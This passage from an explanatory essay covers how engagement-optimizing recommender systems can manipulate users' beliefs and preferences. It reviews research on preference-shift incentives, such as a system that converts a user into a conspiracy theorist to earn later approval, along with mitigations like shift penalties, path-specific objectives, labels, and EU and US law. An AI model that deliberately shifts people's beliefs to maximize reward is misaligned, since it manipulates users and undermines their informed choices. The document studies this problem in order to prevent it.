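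The accounts disagree most about accidental influence. A formula that ranks robbery reports higher because they get replies has no intention to influence the nurse, so it seems odd to say that it manipulates her. But the company's position changes once its engineers learn that the formula frightens people and keep it because engagement is high. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, which describes such a company well. They also stress that designers remain responsible even when a system behaves in ways they didn't foresee.

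### Why later approval proves little

Asking users afterward whether they are glad of a change is a flawed test of manipulation, because the change itself can produce their approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points if it shows him one. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who approves of the change, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because two gains of 100 outweigh the first loss.

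The nurse might likewise come to approve of a feed full of robbery reports because the feed has changed her beliefs. Anyone using a satisfaction survey to judge the feed would then be treating her approval as evidence in favor of the influence that produced it.

Judging the system by what people wanted at the start has its own problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will try to keep him one, and will steer him back toward those beliefs if he later has doubts. Serving people's original preferences can also drive them to abandon those preferences. Derek, another of the paper's characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original wish would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

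The numbers alone can't determine which version of a person should decide. If the system had led Bob to piano lessons that he dreaded at first and later loved, instead of to conspiracy theories, the calculation would be identical, but most people would think the system had done him good. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and each one either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be very useful.

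Their own most cautious proposal permits a policy only if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. An alert about a robbery in progress at the nurse's bus stop would probably pass, since she would want it whether she was calm or worried. A daily digest of last night's robberies would fail if she would prefer to do without it when calm. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is for the system to do nothing.

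The difficulty is smaller for first-order beliefs. Carroll and colleagues group beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single mental state that determines how someone rates the system. But if the nurse thinks 16.8% of events are violent and the true share is 1%, we can tell she is wrong without deciding which version of her to trust. Her approval matters more for how much she wants to read about crime and how much fear she is willing to live with.

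### Predicting and penalizing shifts

Engineers could try to predict how a new ranking would change people before releasing it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested a method for this in the same simulations that showed recommenders pushing users' preferences in one direction.

The method starts with a model of how users change. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users, each of whom saw ten lists and picked one item from each. It learned to infer users' preferences from their past choices and predict their next choice. They could then test a new ranking policy on the model instead of on people. The policy produced a list, the model predicted a pick, the pick was added to the user's history, and the process repeated.

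To judge the predicted changes, they chose two ways that users' preferences could develop that they considered fairly safe. In one, preferences stayed as they were at the start. In the other, they changed as they would with random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers then scored the items that users picked under the new policy by each set of preferences. Low scores meant that the policy had led users to pick things they wouldn't otherwise have liked. During training, the reward for the penalized policies was the sum of engagement and these two scores, weighted equally.

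| Policy | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Immediate engagement, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

For the long-term policy, the penalty raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the penalized policy was trained on that sum. The method also worked when the policy was trained only on the model's predictions, not on the simulated users themselves, and the sum reached 15.52. The model's predictions overestimated the unpenalized policy's score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but still ranked the penalized policy higher.

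Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, which the researchers call slight. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, given that Pinterest's engineers considered a 0.1% rise in weekly users worth reporting. The loss might be smaller on a real site, because the researchers deliberately built a simulation in which changing people's preferences greatly increased engagement. For the short-term policy, engagement rose slightly with the penalty.

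Using the method on beliefs would be harder because a platform records users' clicks but not their estimates of crime, so the company would have to survey some of them regularly. The random baseline is also flawed for studying cultivation. Random posts are a fair sample of what people post, which may already include far too much crime, yet a policy that kept the nurse's beliefs close to that baseline would count as safe.

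*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two firm limits on influence instead of a penalty. One applies to each step and the other to the total over a period, and both are relative to a reference policy. The limit on the total matters most for gradual changes. If the nurse's estimate of violence rose by 0.05 percentage points a day, a limit of 0.1 points a day would never be reached, even though the estimate would rise by 15 points in 300 days.

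### Removing the incentive to change beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid deciding which beliefs a user should have. They call a part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to cause harm by changing it deliberately. Their method rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Whatever the system showed the user in training, the software calculates the reward as if the user's beliefs had followed some baseline, such as staying the same.

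In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, showing a calm nurse alarming items was worth 168, compared with 100 for ordinary ones. Now suppose we calculate these values as if she stays calm whatever she sees. Showing her an alarming item today brings 8 minutes, and returning to ordinary items tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, for a total of 98. This is less than 100, so the system shows her the ordinary item.

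The system would still respond to fear from elsewhere. If a burglary at a friend's home worried the nurse, alarming items would bring 20 minutes instead of 10, and the system would show them every day. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, the path-specific agent takes the short path. So the method removes the incentive to frighten the nurse but leaves the incentive to exploit her fear.

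They also tried the method on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests as delicate. Across 100 runs, interests drifted less than with ordinary training. The recommender was about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw.

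The path-specific method makes people safer only if side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A formula that ranks reports of robberies first because people argue in the comments can cause cultivation as a side effect, without any incentive to change beliefs. Removing the incentive wouldn't help in that case, but a penalty on predicted shifts in belief would apply whatever caused them. The path-specific method also requires a causal model of how beliefs change. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't isolate the effects that the method excludes, so engineers would have to rely on assumptions or a simulation.

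### Shorter horizons, stated wishes and labels

Designers can shorten a system's horizon by changing one number, the discount factor. A system with a shorter horizon can't learn forms of influence that take longer to carry out, and has less time to make up for any reward it loses at first by influencing people. In the nurse example, frightening her was no longer worthwhile at discount factors below 0.4. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can also hide delayed harms. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in the site, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system with a short horizon is also worse at useful tasks that take time, such as teaching mathematics. And if engineers choose between versions after a month-long test, they favor versions that do well over a month, which restores much of the longer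 horizon.

Ranking by what people say they want relies less on impulse. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, it made feeds calmer but removed posts from political opponents. Asking people takes time, and a company that earns money from engagement has little reason to respect an answer like "half an hour a day". Pressing the extra button in Shirali's model would take less effort than answering questions, but enough to make it a believable sign of disapproval. The nurse could use it without skipping the item. The button would work less well if the feed had already changed what she disapproves of.

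Labels could show users how a feed's selection is skewed without changing its ranking. For example, a label could read, "Violence made up 17% of the reports you saw this month and about 1% of reported events in your city." A general notice that the feed is personalized would not show the size of the skew. The label would take little computation, but someone would have to count the city's events and justify the choice of what to count.

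There is little evidence on labels for feeds like this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies the related problem of chatbots with hidden aims. It uses shifts in people's beliefs to test whether an interface helps when it points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. It builds on a study by Shen and colleagues, in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed the beliefs of people who asked them for everyday advice. In a feed of true reports, any single post may not contain a tactic for such an interface to point out.

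Disclosure also needs to come with a choice. If the nurse learned that her feed made violence look about 17 times as common as it is, and she had no way to change the feed, the influence would no longer be hidden, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

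*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the law, argues that software can act "purposefully" without reasoning like a human. A systematic pattern of influence that serves an objective could be enough, while a chance effect would not. On that reading, the ban could cover a system that had learned to frighten people because doing so served its objective.

Article 5 would still be hard to apply to a slow change in how people see risk. If the nurse takes taxis for a year, no single post impaired her judgment, and a court might not consider the fares significant harm. The ban does cover effects on groups, which helps because an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is visible only in a group. Proving such a shift would probably take a large randomized comparison, which usually only the company can run.

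In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one that chooses or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Both laws make some exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user asked to see. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, who proposed rules in September 2025, issues final ones. That same month, a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place. As passed, California's law also requires platforms to check users' ages from January 1, 2027.

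Neither state law protects the nurse, who is an adult. For a 15-year-old, removing personalized ranking might prevent some distortion, but only as a side effect, since a feed that showed every teenager in the city the same 20 crimes would be legal.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closer. Its strictest rules require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A list of the city's most popular posts would qualify, even if its selection weight for violence were 20. But everyone would see the same list, so one published correction would work for all of them.

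The same companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their ranking systems, and take steps to reduce them. The act's list of risks includes harm to civic discourse, public security, public health and mental well-being. A gradual rise in fear among millions of users could fall under several of these, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended it or that it harmed a particular person. But the act doesn't mention distorted beliefs about danger or require companies to ask users how common they think crime is. A company that measures only engagement and complaints could complete its assessment every year without learning that its users had become more afraid.
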